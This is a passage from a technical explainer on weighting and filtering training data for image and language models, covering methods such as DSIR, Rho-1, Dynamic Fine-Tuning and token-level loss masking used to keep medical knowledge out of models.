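OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, a linear probe that computes a weighted sum of features from a small version of the image-and-text network CLIP. The company worried that a more powerful classifier would learn the exact rule that the filters applied. Every image left in the training set had passed the filters, and removing 5% of the data had made each remaining image more probable by the same factor. The exact ratio p/q is 0.95 for all of them, so the weights are equal and leave the training distribution unchanged.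 The identity fails here because the filtered data do not cover the target, which includes the removed images. A weak classifier distinguishes only broad categories, each of which still contains some images after filtering. A harmless photograph of a woman can then stand in for removed photographs of women without bringing back their content.

OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, and its behaviour moved much closer to that of the unfiltered model on the examples of bias found earlier. In a weighted count of the captions, the changes in how often "woman" and "man" appeared shrank to about 1%, in opposite directions. This count checks the weights but not the generated images. Even a perfect correction would only have restored the bias of the original dataset.

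Repeating an example also gives it more weight, often by accident. An image with a hundred near-copies in the dataset has roughly a hundred times the influence of a unique one. OpenAI generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training data and found a few hundred that reproduced a training image. Nearly all were simple graphics with many near-copies, such as the same clock showing different times. OpenAI then grouped similar images into clusters and kept one image from each set of near-copies, which removed almost a quarter of the dataset. In a test, one round of clustering caught 85% of the duplicate pairs, and five different rounds together caught 97%. People slightly preferred images from a model trained on the remaining data, and OpenAI found no copied images when it repeated the search.

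For the next version, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for important sub-categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. More precise filters leave less bias for weights to correct, but they do not determine what the right proportions are. By default, DALL·E 3 still generated people who were disproportionately white, female and young, so OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe a wider range of people.

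### Weights that depend on the noise

Diffusion models, which dominate image generation, offer another way to keep the odds from becoming extreme. Training adds a random amount of noise to an image, from almost none to enough to hide it completely, and the model learns to remove it.

In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) first applied the method of Choi and colleagues unchanged, with one fixed weight per image. The collected faces were 80% women, and the reference set was an eighth as large. The classifier gave more than three quarters of the collected images a weight below 0.01, so the model was in effect learning almost entirely from the reference set. If the reference set was balanced and gender was the only difference, the correct weights were 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men. Kim and colleagues attribute the error to the small number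 of reference images and the difficulty of estimating ratios for data as complex as photographs.

Noise makes the two sets harder to tell apart, so a classifier that sees noisy images gives less extreme odds. Kim and colleagues therefore trained one classifier for all noise levels and made each image's weight depend on its noise level. In a two-dimensional test where the true ratio was known, the total error in the ratio fell to 39% of the error with fixed weights. They also used the ratio to correct the direction the model learns to follow when it removes noise. The correction they added is the direction in which the ratio rises fastest, along which an image becomes more typical of the target.

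They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after making some classes rare. The scores below measure the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The percentages give the size of the reference set relative to the unbalanced collection.

| Training | Reference set of 5% | Reference set of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set only | 16.47 | 5.19 |
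| All images, unweighted | 12.99 | 7.35 |
| Fixed weights | 15.79 | 4.28 |
| Noise-dependent weights and correction | 11.51 | 4.06 |

With the small reference set, fixed weights did worse than no weights. Noise-dependent weights alone did not help much either. With a 5% reference set, they scored 13.27, while the correction alone scored 11.62. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing what the model learned to predict, and very little from weighting the images.

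### Sampling text to match a target

With text, developers more often apply importance weights by sampling, drawing each document with probability proportional to its weight and then giving the drawn documents equal weight in training. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSIR, a fast method of this kind that needs no neural network.

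DSIR first reduces each text to counts of words and pairs of neighbouring words. The text "rain fell" has three such features: "rain", "fell" and "rain fell". A hash function, which turns any string into a number, assigns each feature to one of 10,000 buckets, so every text becomes a list of 10,000 counts. DSIR then measures what share of all features falls into each bucket, once for a sample of the target and once for the raw data. Treating the features as independent, it computes the weight of a text as

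w(x) = Πⱼ [ target share of bucket j / raw share of bucket j ]^(count of bucket j in x)

Products of this kind quickly become extreme. A passage of 128 words has 255 features. If each feature were 2% more likely in the target, the weight would be 156, and at 5% it would be about 250,000. Multiplying the loss by such weights would leave an effective sample size close to one.

DSIR avoids this in its last step by sampling without replacement. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each weight and keeps the texts with the highest totals, which is equivalent to drawing them one by one in proportion to their weights. A text with an enormous weight is almost certain to be selected, but only once. The effect is similar to that of clipping, including the drawback that the selected data only approximate the target. Selecting 100 million documents from the Pile took 4.5 hours on one machine with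 96 processor cores.

Xie and colleagues used DSIR to choose text for further training RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They tested it on eight classification tasks involving scientific papers, news and reviews, and selected text from the Pile separately for each task. The scores are F1, averaged over the tasks and five runs.

| Text for further training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 82.20 |
| Random choice | 82.58 |
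| Classifier with GPT-3's noisy threshold | 82.88 |
| DSIR with a classifier's odds as weights | 83.15–83.19 |
| Sources chosen by experts | 83.46 |
| Classifier, highest scores only | 83.65 |
| DSIR | 83.76 |

DSIR is useful because it matched the experts' choice of sources using only a sample of the target. Its lead over the classifier heuristic is less impressive than it looks, because two of the eight tasks account for over 70% of it. Simply taking the classifier's highest-scoring examples came within 0.11 points of DSIR, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs on several tasks. Weights from counted features also did better than weights from a classifier's odds, even after Xie and colleagues calibrated the classifiers, which supports the earlier warning about calibration.

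How closely the data matched the target seemed to matter more than the method of matching. Across eight selection methods, the average score correlated at 0.82 with the reduction in KL divergence from the target, measured on the hashed features. A developer can compute that reduction without training a model. When Xie and colleagues paired each task with the least suitable text chosen for another task, scores fell by 6% on average and by 30% in the worst case.

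For a general-purpose model trained from scratch, with Wikipedia and books as the target, DSIR scored 82.3 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 80.3 for random choice and 79.9 for the classifier with the noisy threshold. Keeping only the texts with the highest weights scored 81.4, so DSIR's random draw, which preserves variety, helped somewhat.

Later results with DSIR have been mixed. It did no better than random choice in Yu and colleagues' comparison, which used Wikipedia as the target but tested quite different skills. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) found it better than the alternatives on most tasks, but noted that word counts ignore context. Researchers still compare new methods with DSIR, as *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) does.

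### Matching meaning instead of words

A newer method replaces word counts with clusters of passages that have similar meanings. *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (2024) introduced the idea, and *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024) extended it to millions of clusters. A passage's weight is its cluster's share of a small specialist dataset divided by that cluster's share of the general corpus. The method assumes that specialist and general passages in the same cluster are interchangeable. Grangier and colleagues sampled clusters instead of weighting the loss, because sampling uses little computation on low-weight passages and gives less noisy updates.

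If there are too few clusters, the passages in each one differ too much to be interchangeable, but if there are too many, the specialist dataset is too small to give reliable frequencies. About 260,000 clusters worked best in most tests. Targeting the training data at ARC, a science test, raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the test's easier questions from 58.4% to 71.3%. A model of this size trained on targeted data also beat an ordinary model five times larger on ARC, using about a thirtieth of the training computation.

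Aiming at one target lowered accuracy on some other tests. Aiming at ARC lowered accuracy on MMLU from 30.1% to 28.9%, and aiming at mathematical and programming problems lowered accuracy on the easier ARC questions to 42.4%. Combining the three targets avoided these losses, and the resulting model beat the ordinary one on every test.

The method's benefit disappeared when Grangier and colleagues cut the general corpus to 120 billion tokens, the same number the model trained on. Because the weights favoured a few clusters, the model saw each selected passage 22.5 times on average. This is the same problem of effective sample size, since sampling replaces large weights in the loss with repeated passages.

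*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested matching on a much larger scale, with more than 500 models. Its method ranks documents by their similarity to examples from the training portions of standard tests. Models trained on the selected documents matched the performance of models trained on DCLM-Baseline with less than half the computation. Selecting documents to match the tests used for evaluation gives an obvious advantage, but a version that targeted different tests also beat DCLM-Baseline at every scale. The best selection changed with model size, as the developers of Beam also found.

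Other methods weight examples without specifying a target distribution. In *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025), a separate network takes a whole batch as input and assigns a weight to each example. *ToReMi* (2025) adjusts weights according to an example's topics and the model's loss on them. A high loss can mean that the model still has much to learn from the text, or that the text is just noise.

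### Weighting whole data sources

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, distinguishes weighting single examples from weighting whole sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics. With one weight per source, the developer doesn't have to estimate a ratio for every document, but still has to find the right weights. An early method, DoReMi, learns them by distributionally robust optimisation, which improves the worst result across the sources instead of the average. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), the importance of each source shifts with the amount of data, so weights found in small experiments can be wrong at full scale, where searching for them directly takes too much compute.

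Developers usually apply such weights by changing how much of each source the model is trained on. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the amounts fixed and changed only the loss weights. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7 to 38.6. The score on MMLU also rose, from 31.4 to 32.3, although the general knowledge text now had less relative weight.

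The identity implies that a 7-to-1 mixture with double weight on mathematics has the same target as an unweighted 7-to-2 mixture. The two can still produce different models, because training is finite and noisy. The mixture determines how many examples from each source the model trains on, while the weights determine how far each source moves the model at every step, as if each source had its own learning rate. Li and colleagues proved that, for a simple linear model with two unrelated sources, no mixture with a single learning rate can match the results of separately tuned weights on both sources at once.

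They also proposed a rule for setting the weights during training, which they call LARE:

weight of a source ∝ 1 / √(current loss on that source)

The weights are scaled to average 1, and a source with a high loss gets less weight, on the reasoning that it produces noisier updates. In the experiment with 30 billion tokens, the weight for mathematics settled at about 2.4 times that for knowledge, close to the best fixed value, without a separate search. With 240 billion tokens and some added code, the rule raised GSM8K from 29.7 to 46.8 and MMLU from 34.1 to 35.0. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small gain on MMLU could be chance, but the gain in mathematics is probably too large to be.

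LARE goes against the common practice of giving more weight to examples with a higher loss. *DataFlex* describes one such method, by Sow and colleagues, that also improved results. The two methods may be compatible, since LARE compares sources and Sow and colleagues' method compares examples. Mathematics can have a lower average loss than general text because so many of its symbols are predictable, but the few that are hard to predict may still be the ones worth learning.

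## Weighting tokens by how much they teach

Weighting a source or document gives all its tokens the same weight, but a model can learn far more from some tokens than from others. A page from a mathematics forum may contain a good proof surrounded by user names, time stamps and menu text. Even within the proof, many tokens are so easy to predict from the ones before that a trained model has nothing left to learn from them.

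In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured how unevenly a model learns from different tokens. They trained TinyLlama, an already pretrained language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. After every billion tokens, they checked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell noticeably on only 26% of these, stayed low throughout on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. On many tokens the loss also fluctuated without settling, and many of these tokens turned out to be noise. The 51% would presumably be smaller for a model trained from scratch.

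### Rho-1 and excess loss

Lin and colleagues then trained models, which they named Rho-1, only on the tokens that seemed worth learning. The method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on a small set of trusted text.
2. Use it to compute a loss for every token in the large, mixed corpus.
3. Train the main model on that corpus, but in each batch count only the tokens with the highest excess loss.

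excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

The other tokens serve only as context. Since a loss is a negative log-probability, the excess loss is also the logarithm of a ratio:

excess loss = log [ reference model's probability / training model's probability ]

An excess loss of 3 means the reference model gives the token 20 times the probability the training model does. This ratio resembles an importance weight, with the trusted text as the target, but Rho-1 uses it only to rank tokens.

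Suppose a batch consists of four tokens from a forum page, with the invented losses below, and the developer keeps the top half.

| Token | Loss of model in training | Loss of reference model | Excess loss | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of", after "the sum" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | no |
| "47", the answer to an addition | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | yes |
| "squared", in a formula | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | yes |
| a forum member's user name | 9.0 | 9.2 | −0.2 | no |

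The user name accounts for 60% of the total loss, so a rule that picked tokens by loss alone would choose it first. But the reference model can't predict it either, which suggests there is nothing in it to learn. "Of" drops out because the model already predicts it well. "47" will also drop out once the model's loss on it falls to about 1.0.

The rule would also skip a true but obscure fact that the trusted text never mentions, because the reference model would predict it as poorly as it predicts a user name. And because the rule keeps a fixed share of each batch, two of the four tokens would count even if all four were user names.

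### Where the gains came from

For mathematics, the trusted text was half a billion tokens of synthetic and hand-picked material, and the large corpus was OpenWebMath, 14 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. Lin and colleagues continued training TinyLlama on the top 60% of tokens and Mistral 7B, a larger model, on the top 70%. Each baseline was the same starting model trained on every token of OpenWebMath. The scores are average accuracy on nine tests, mostly of mathematics.

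| Starting model | Before | Every token | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 13.4 | 21.6 | 38.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.0 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The larger model came close to DeepSeekMath 7B, which scored 68.4 after training on 500 billion tokens.

Comparing Rho-1 with this baseline does not isolate the effect of selection, because only Rho-1 benefited from the curated text, through its reference model. Some of that text consisted of synthetic problems much like those in the tests. The researchers also trained the reference model on OpenWebMath itself and scored tokens by its loss and by its uncertainty about the next token. This raised the average over six of the tests by at most 3.3 points, compared with 22.6 points when the reference model was trained on the curated text. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from steering training toward a particular kind of text, as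 DSIR does with whole documents, and only a little from removing noise.

Later training also narrowed the gap. After both versions of each model had trained on the same 69,000 worked solutions, Rho-1 led by 6.2 points with TinyLlama and 2.7 with Mistral, though some of the tests differed from those in the earlier comparison.

Two other groups have since tested Rho-1, with different results. Chai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training*, repeated the mathematics experiment with TinyLlama and their faster version of the method, keeping half the tokens. The model averaged 27.3 on nine tests, compared with 17.8 after training on every token. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on general text. Rho-1 averaged 38.5% on their nine tests, compared with 38.4% for plain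 training.

Lin and colleagues reported a gain of 6.8 points from continued training on a mixture of general text, code and mathematics, with the largest improvements in code and mathematics. These findings would make sense if excess loss helps mainly when the developer has a narrow target and trusted text that represents it well.

### Selecting without a reference model

Bal and colleagues wanted to avoid the reference model, which takes computation to train and needs trusted text. Their method, ESLM, scores each token in a batch by the model's own loss or by the entropy of its prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. It then trains only on the tokens that score above a chosen percentile, by default the top 90%.

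The threshold comes from finance, where "value at risk" is the loss that only a given share of outcomes exceed. With the loss as the score, ESLM minimises the average loss over the hardest tokens instead of all tokens. An adaptive version drops more tokens when the average score of the hard ones falls and fewer when it rises. In the four-token example, keeping the three highest losses would remove "of" but keep the user name. ESLM therefore saves effort on easy tokens, but its loss-based version cannot remove noise that the model finds hard to predict.

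ESLM's gains were small. For models with 124 to 774 million parameters, it reached the same loss on held-out text as plain training with 5.85% less computation on average. Backpropagation, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about two thirds of the computation in training, so skipping it for a tenth of the tokens would save about 6.6% by itself. The model may therefore not have learned any faster per step. On the nine tests, ESLM averaged 39.1% and plain training 38.4%, and half of that difference comes from three more correct answers on a test with 100 questions.

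### Why ignoring a token saves so little time

Giving a token's loss a weight of zero does not automatically save the computation spent on that token. Chai and colleagues calculated that ignoring the loss on 40% of tokens shortens training by only 1.2%. The forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, takes as long as before because the model still uses the ignored tokens as context for the others.

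The backward pass, which carries the errors back through the network, starts with an error signal of zero for every dropped token. But a kept token's prediction draws on earlier tokens through attention, the mechanism with which a transformer combines information from different positions. Its error signal therefore flows back into the dropped tokens as well, and below the last attention layer the signal is no longer zero for them. TinyLlama has 22 layers, and only the last one saves any work:

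40% / 22 ≈ 1.8% of the backward pass, and 1.8% × 66% ≈ 1.2% of all training time

Chai and colleagues' system, Centrifuge, also discards the error signals that flow into dropped tokens through attention, at every layer. This leaves matrices with many rows of zeros. Standard software for such matrices is faster than ordinary multiplication only when more than 95% of the entries are zero, and it is ten times slower when 40% are. Centrifuge therefore removes the rows of zeros and multiplies the smaller matrices in the ordinary way. With half of the tokens dropped, training time fell by 17.9–34.7% for models with 1.1 to 40 billion parameters.

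Discarding these signals changes what the model learns, because it no longer learns to represent a dropped token in a way that helps it predict the kept ones. In the researchers' tests, the models trained just as well with this change as without it. However, the timings leave out the reference model. If the reference model is as large as the model in training, scoring the corpus takes one more forward pass, or about a third of the compute of ordinary training. That would cancel most or all of the saving unless several training runs share the same scores.

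### Fine-tuning as a kind of reinforcement learning

Developers also weight tokens in fine-tuning, where a pretrained model trains on a much smaller set of example answers, usually with the same loss. Models fine-tuned this way often do worse on unfamiliar problems than models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it produces itself. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a weight implicit in the ordinary loss.

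Let p be the probability that the model gives to an example answer. Suppose that reinforcement learning pays a reward of 1 for exactly this answer and 0 for any other. The average reward is then p, and training moves the parameters in the direction that raises p fastest, written ∇p. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers −log p instead, which moves them by

∇ log p = (1/p) × ∇p

The direction is the same, but the step is 1/p times as large. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/p for an exact match. The reward is 2 for an answer with probability 1/2 and 100 for one with probability 1/100. *GFT* (2026) derives the same equivalence and calls ordinary fine-tuning a degenerate form of reinforcement learning, because the model learns only from answers that match the example exactly.

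Wu and colleagues cancel the factor 1/p by multiplying the loss by p. They do this for each token separately and call the method Dynamic Fine-Tuning, or DFT:

DFT loss on a token = −p × log p, with the first p held constant

The software treats the first p as a fixed training weight. Otherwise the model could reduce its loss on an improbable token by making that token even less probable.

The researchers fine-tuned several models on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions and averaged their accuracy over five tests.

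| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

On the harder tests, ordinary fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse. It lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on olympiad problems from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%.

### A simpler explanation for the gains

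These are large improvements for a one-line code change, but the derivation may not explain them. Wu and colleagues argue that the factor 1/p makes updates excessively large when p is small, but ∇p is also small then, so the two largely cancel. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of the gradient on the correct token's raw score, the number that the network computes before turning scores into probabilities. In ordinary fine-tuning it is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1, and in DFT it is p(1 − p).

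| Probability of the correct token | Push in ordinary fine-tuning | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The derivation is also about whole answers, but weighting by the probability of the whole answer did not work. With that weighting, the smaller Qwen model scored 15.8, slightly less than before fine-tuning. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, so the model learns almost nothing from it. The successful version in effect rewards each correct token separately.

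DFT may work simply because it makes a model ignore improbable tokens, many of which are not worth imitating. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "let". A solution can often be worded differently at such points and still be just as correct. Li and colleagues found that the ordinary loss worked about as well as an objective equivalent to DFT when they left out every token with a probability below 0.2. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 38.2 with this cut-off and 36.5 with the DFT objective.

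### Where Dynamic Fine-Tuning fails

Ignoring improbable tokens works poorly when the model needs to learn those tokens. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues concluded that DFT reinforces a model's existing predictions.

Li and colleagues tested this more systematically. They measured how well a model knew a subject by the average probability it gave to the training answers before training on them. Their comparison included puzzles that ask the model to read text drawn with keyboard characters, which it had probably never seen in pretraining.

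| Task and model | Average probability beforehand | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5 7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The score of zero is unsurprising, because at a probability of 0.01 the push in DFT is only a hundredth of the ordinary one. The results also depend on model size. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow general instructions, the ordinary loss worked better for a model with 3 billion parameters, but the DFT objective worked better for one with 14 billion. In mathematics, DFT's advantage kept growing up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models may therefore benefit from DFT on more tasks, though probably not when they have to learn new facts.

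Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found DFT unstable outside some kinds of reasoning. To fix this, they add a KL-divergence penalty that keeps the model close to where it started.

DFT also loses the coverage that likelihood training provides. Suppose 60% of the examples continue a text one way and 40% another. The ordinary loss is lowest when the model reproduces these proportions. DFT follows the gradient of 1 − p, whose average is lowest when the model always chooses the more common continuation. This is harmless in mathematics if both continuations lead to the right answer, but DFT would suppress a rare dialect or an uncommon but correct fact just as it would a typing error.

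### Weighting by how far the model has moved

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same resemblance but arrive at a different weight. Suppose that a reference model wrote a set of answers and that somebody kept only the good ones. The average reward of the model in training can be written as an average over the reference model's answers, with each reward multiplied by

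ratio = probability under the model in training / probability under the reference model

For any positive ratio, ratio ≥ 1 + log(ratio). Replacing the ratio with the right-hand side gives the ordinary fine-tuning objective on the good answers, plus terms that do not depend on the model. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore maximises a lower bound on the average reward, which explains why it works at all. The two sides are equal when the ratio is 1, and the bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the reference model. If the model has become twice as likely to give an answer, the right-hand side is 1.69 instead of 2, and at ten times as likely it is 3.3 instead of 10.

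Importance-weighted fine-tuning multiplies the loss by the ratio, which keeps the bound closer to the true reward. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the method as limiting the weights to between 0.2 and 1.8. A token whose probability has risen from 0.010 to 0.015 would have a weight of 1.5, compared with 0.015 in DFT, so a model can still learn from improbable tokens as long as their probability has not fallen far.

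Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It has only 30 questions, so each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* also presents a method that limits how much the model changes during training, and reports that it trained similarly to importance-weighted fine-tuning but performed better in the end.

### Keeping tokens or weighting them

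*Token Cleaning* (2025) applies an idea similar to excess loss in fine-tuning. It scores each token in an example answer by how much its probability changes between a base model and an updated reference model, then masks low-scoring tokens. The developer can keep the reference model fixed or update it during training. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as keeping tokens that are difficult but learnable.

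Their position paper argues that all fine-tuning should weight tokens, and that more data and larger models will not remove the need. It argues in part that easy tokens use up most of the updates. But a single easy token gets a smaller push than a hard one, since the push is 1 − p and p is high for easy tokens, so this argument works only if easy tokens far outnumber hard ones.

The paper is more convincing on whether to drop tokens or give them graded weights. Graded weights can in principle come closer to the desired distribution, but they need accurate scores, because a large weight on a wrongly scored token magnifies the mistake. Dropping tokens is cruder but tolerates errors better. Shen and colleagues also warn that a score based on the model's own confidence can reinforce confident mistakes, as DFT did with factual questions. Their summary table gets both Rho-1 and DFT backwards, listing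 Rho-1 as keeping tokens on which the model already does better than the reference model, and DFT as using a weight of 1 − p.

### When to learn from an improbable token

Such mix-ups are easy to make because researchers disagree about whether improbable tokens should get more weight or less. Focal loss, an older method from image recognition, multiplies the loss by a power of 1 − p, which gives hard examples more weight. Wu and colleagues deliberately give them less, arguing that earlier models learned too little from their data, whereas large language models are more likely to memorise it.

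MiLe, a 2024 loss function for pretraining, also gives more weight to hard tokens, but it measures difficulty by the entropy of the whole prediction. Error Norm Truncation, a method for noisy data, drops tokens when the prediction is too far from what actually came next. The two conflict less than they appear to, because they respond to different kinds of hard token. Suppose that a model gives the actual next token a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. If the other 99% goes to a single token, the distance that Error Norm Truncation measures is 1.40, close to the maximum of 1.41. If the 99% is spread evenly over 99 tokens, the distance is only 0.99. Error Norm Truncation is therefore more likely to drop the token in the first case, while MiLe gives more weight to the token in the second, where the prediction has higher entropy.

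The right choice depends on the model and the data. Early in pretraining, a model assigns low probability to most tokens because it has learned so little, so those low probabilities are weak evidence of errors in the text. Giving hard tokens extra weight makes sense then, provided the text is fairly clean. There is more reason to ignore improbable tokens when fine-tuning a strong model on long solutions in a familiar subject. Li and colleagues suggest checking the probabilities that the model gives to sample answers before choosing a loss, but they caution that these probabilities can mislead when the model is confidently wrong.

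A model's own probability for a token cannot show whether the token is noise or a fact the model has yet to learn. In the four-token example, the model gave "47" a probability of 1.8% and the user name about 0.01%. DFT would nearly ignore both, while a rule that gives more weight to high-loss tokens would emphasise both. Rho-1 can distinguish them because its reference model was trained on trusted text in which sums have correct answers. Excess loss would be no better than the model's own probability on subjects that the trusted text does not cover.

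## Masking the tokens that carry unwanted content

Rho-1 gives zero weight to tokens from which a model would learn little. Developers can also give zero weight to tokens that would teach a model something developers do not want it to know. The reason to work token by token is that such material is often scattered through documents that are otherwise worth keeping.

A model can learn some of a language from very little text, as GPT-2 did with French. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes that remained, or 0.025%. Some of the French was in English pages, such as a news report that quoted a Canadian politician in French and then translated the remark. Given a few example translations in its prompt, GPT-2 still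 scored 11.5 on BLEU when translating French into English. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, and the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5 at the time. GPT-2 scored only 5 from English into French, so it had learned to read some French but could hardly write it.

Medical text is scattered in a similar way. Rathi and Radford counted the medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Only 23% of documents had none, 37% were more than a tenth medical, and the other 40% fell in between. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical text in the pages it keeps.

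### One sentence, masked and removed

Suppose a page of naval history contains the sentence "The captain caught malaria, took quinine and sailed for Lima in June", and a classifier marks the words "malaria, took quinine".

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The whole sentence | Every word |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | "The captain caught" and "and sailed for Lima in June" |
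| Token removal | "The captain caught ▢ ▢ ▢ and sailed for Lima in June" | The same words as with loss masking |

Ordinary training on this sentence teaches the model to associate quinine with malaria. Neither form of token filtering, loss masking or token removal, trains it to write either word. But with loss masking, the model still uses "quinine" as context when it predicts "sailed", and its error on "sailed" changes how it represents "quinine". After many such sentences it might learn that people who take quinine tend to recover, even though it was never trained to produce the word.

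Removing the tokens closes that route but leaves gaps in the text. The naval page is still easy to follow with three words missing, but a biology page with a gap in every second line may not be, and the model then has to learn biology from broken sentences.

### Medicine out, biology kept

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu. They chose that corpus because even their largest models learned too little medicine from ordinary web text to give a useful baseline. The forget domain included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not psychology, public health or non-medical genetics. Biology was the closest retain domain. They measured each model's loss on medical articles from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and papers from other fields.

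To compare the two kinds of filter, the researchers varied the thresholds so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. They compared models with the same medical loss, meaning that the filters had kept medicine out equally well. The token-filtered models had lower loss on biology. In classifier terms, token filtering reached the same recall with higher precision.

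A later experiment had less clear-cut results. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on the same corpus with each filter, as baselines for their own method. Their document filter dropped 20% of the text. Their token filter, which used removal, dropped 15%, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with no filtering.

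| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

Token removal did roughly twice as much damage as document removal to both medicine and biology, usually while removing less text. The ratio between the two losses was therefore nearly the same for both filters at every size. This does not refute the comparison at equal recall, because Glarou and Jaggi give these exam losses for only one threshold per filter at each size. A document filter strict enough to match the token filter on medicine might have hurt biology far more. Token removal will probably still cause some loss in the neighbouring subject.

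Token removal also slightly raised the loss on ordinary non-medical pages, by 0.02 to 0.06, while document filtering lowered it by 0.02 to 0.03. This is probably because dropping a document makes room for another one, whereas the blank left by a removed token still takes up space in the training run and the model learns almost nothing from it.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express their main result as a compute slowdown. They take a model trained on filtered data, measure its loss on medical text, and estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

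slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medicine was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Both figures rose with model size.

The researchers increased parameters and training text roughly in proportion, so computation grew with the square of the model's size. A 7,000-fold difference in computation therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in model size. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. With document filtering, it predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters.

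Loss falls very slowly as computation grows, so a slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. If loss were proportional to computation to the power −0.05, for example, a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a 56% higher loss, and a slowdown of 30 to a 19% higher loss. The slowdown also describes training a new model on general text. An attacker who has the filtered model can instead fine-tune it directly on medical text, using a tiny fraction of that computation.

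Loss masking also has to run from the start of training. In tests with models of up to 521 million parameters, delaying it until 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective on this scale.

### Examinations and free answers

Loss on medical text somewhat overstates how well loss masking works, because a model that was not trained to predict medical words will predict them badly whatever else it has learned. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their largest models some further training in answering questions, then tested them with questions.

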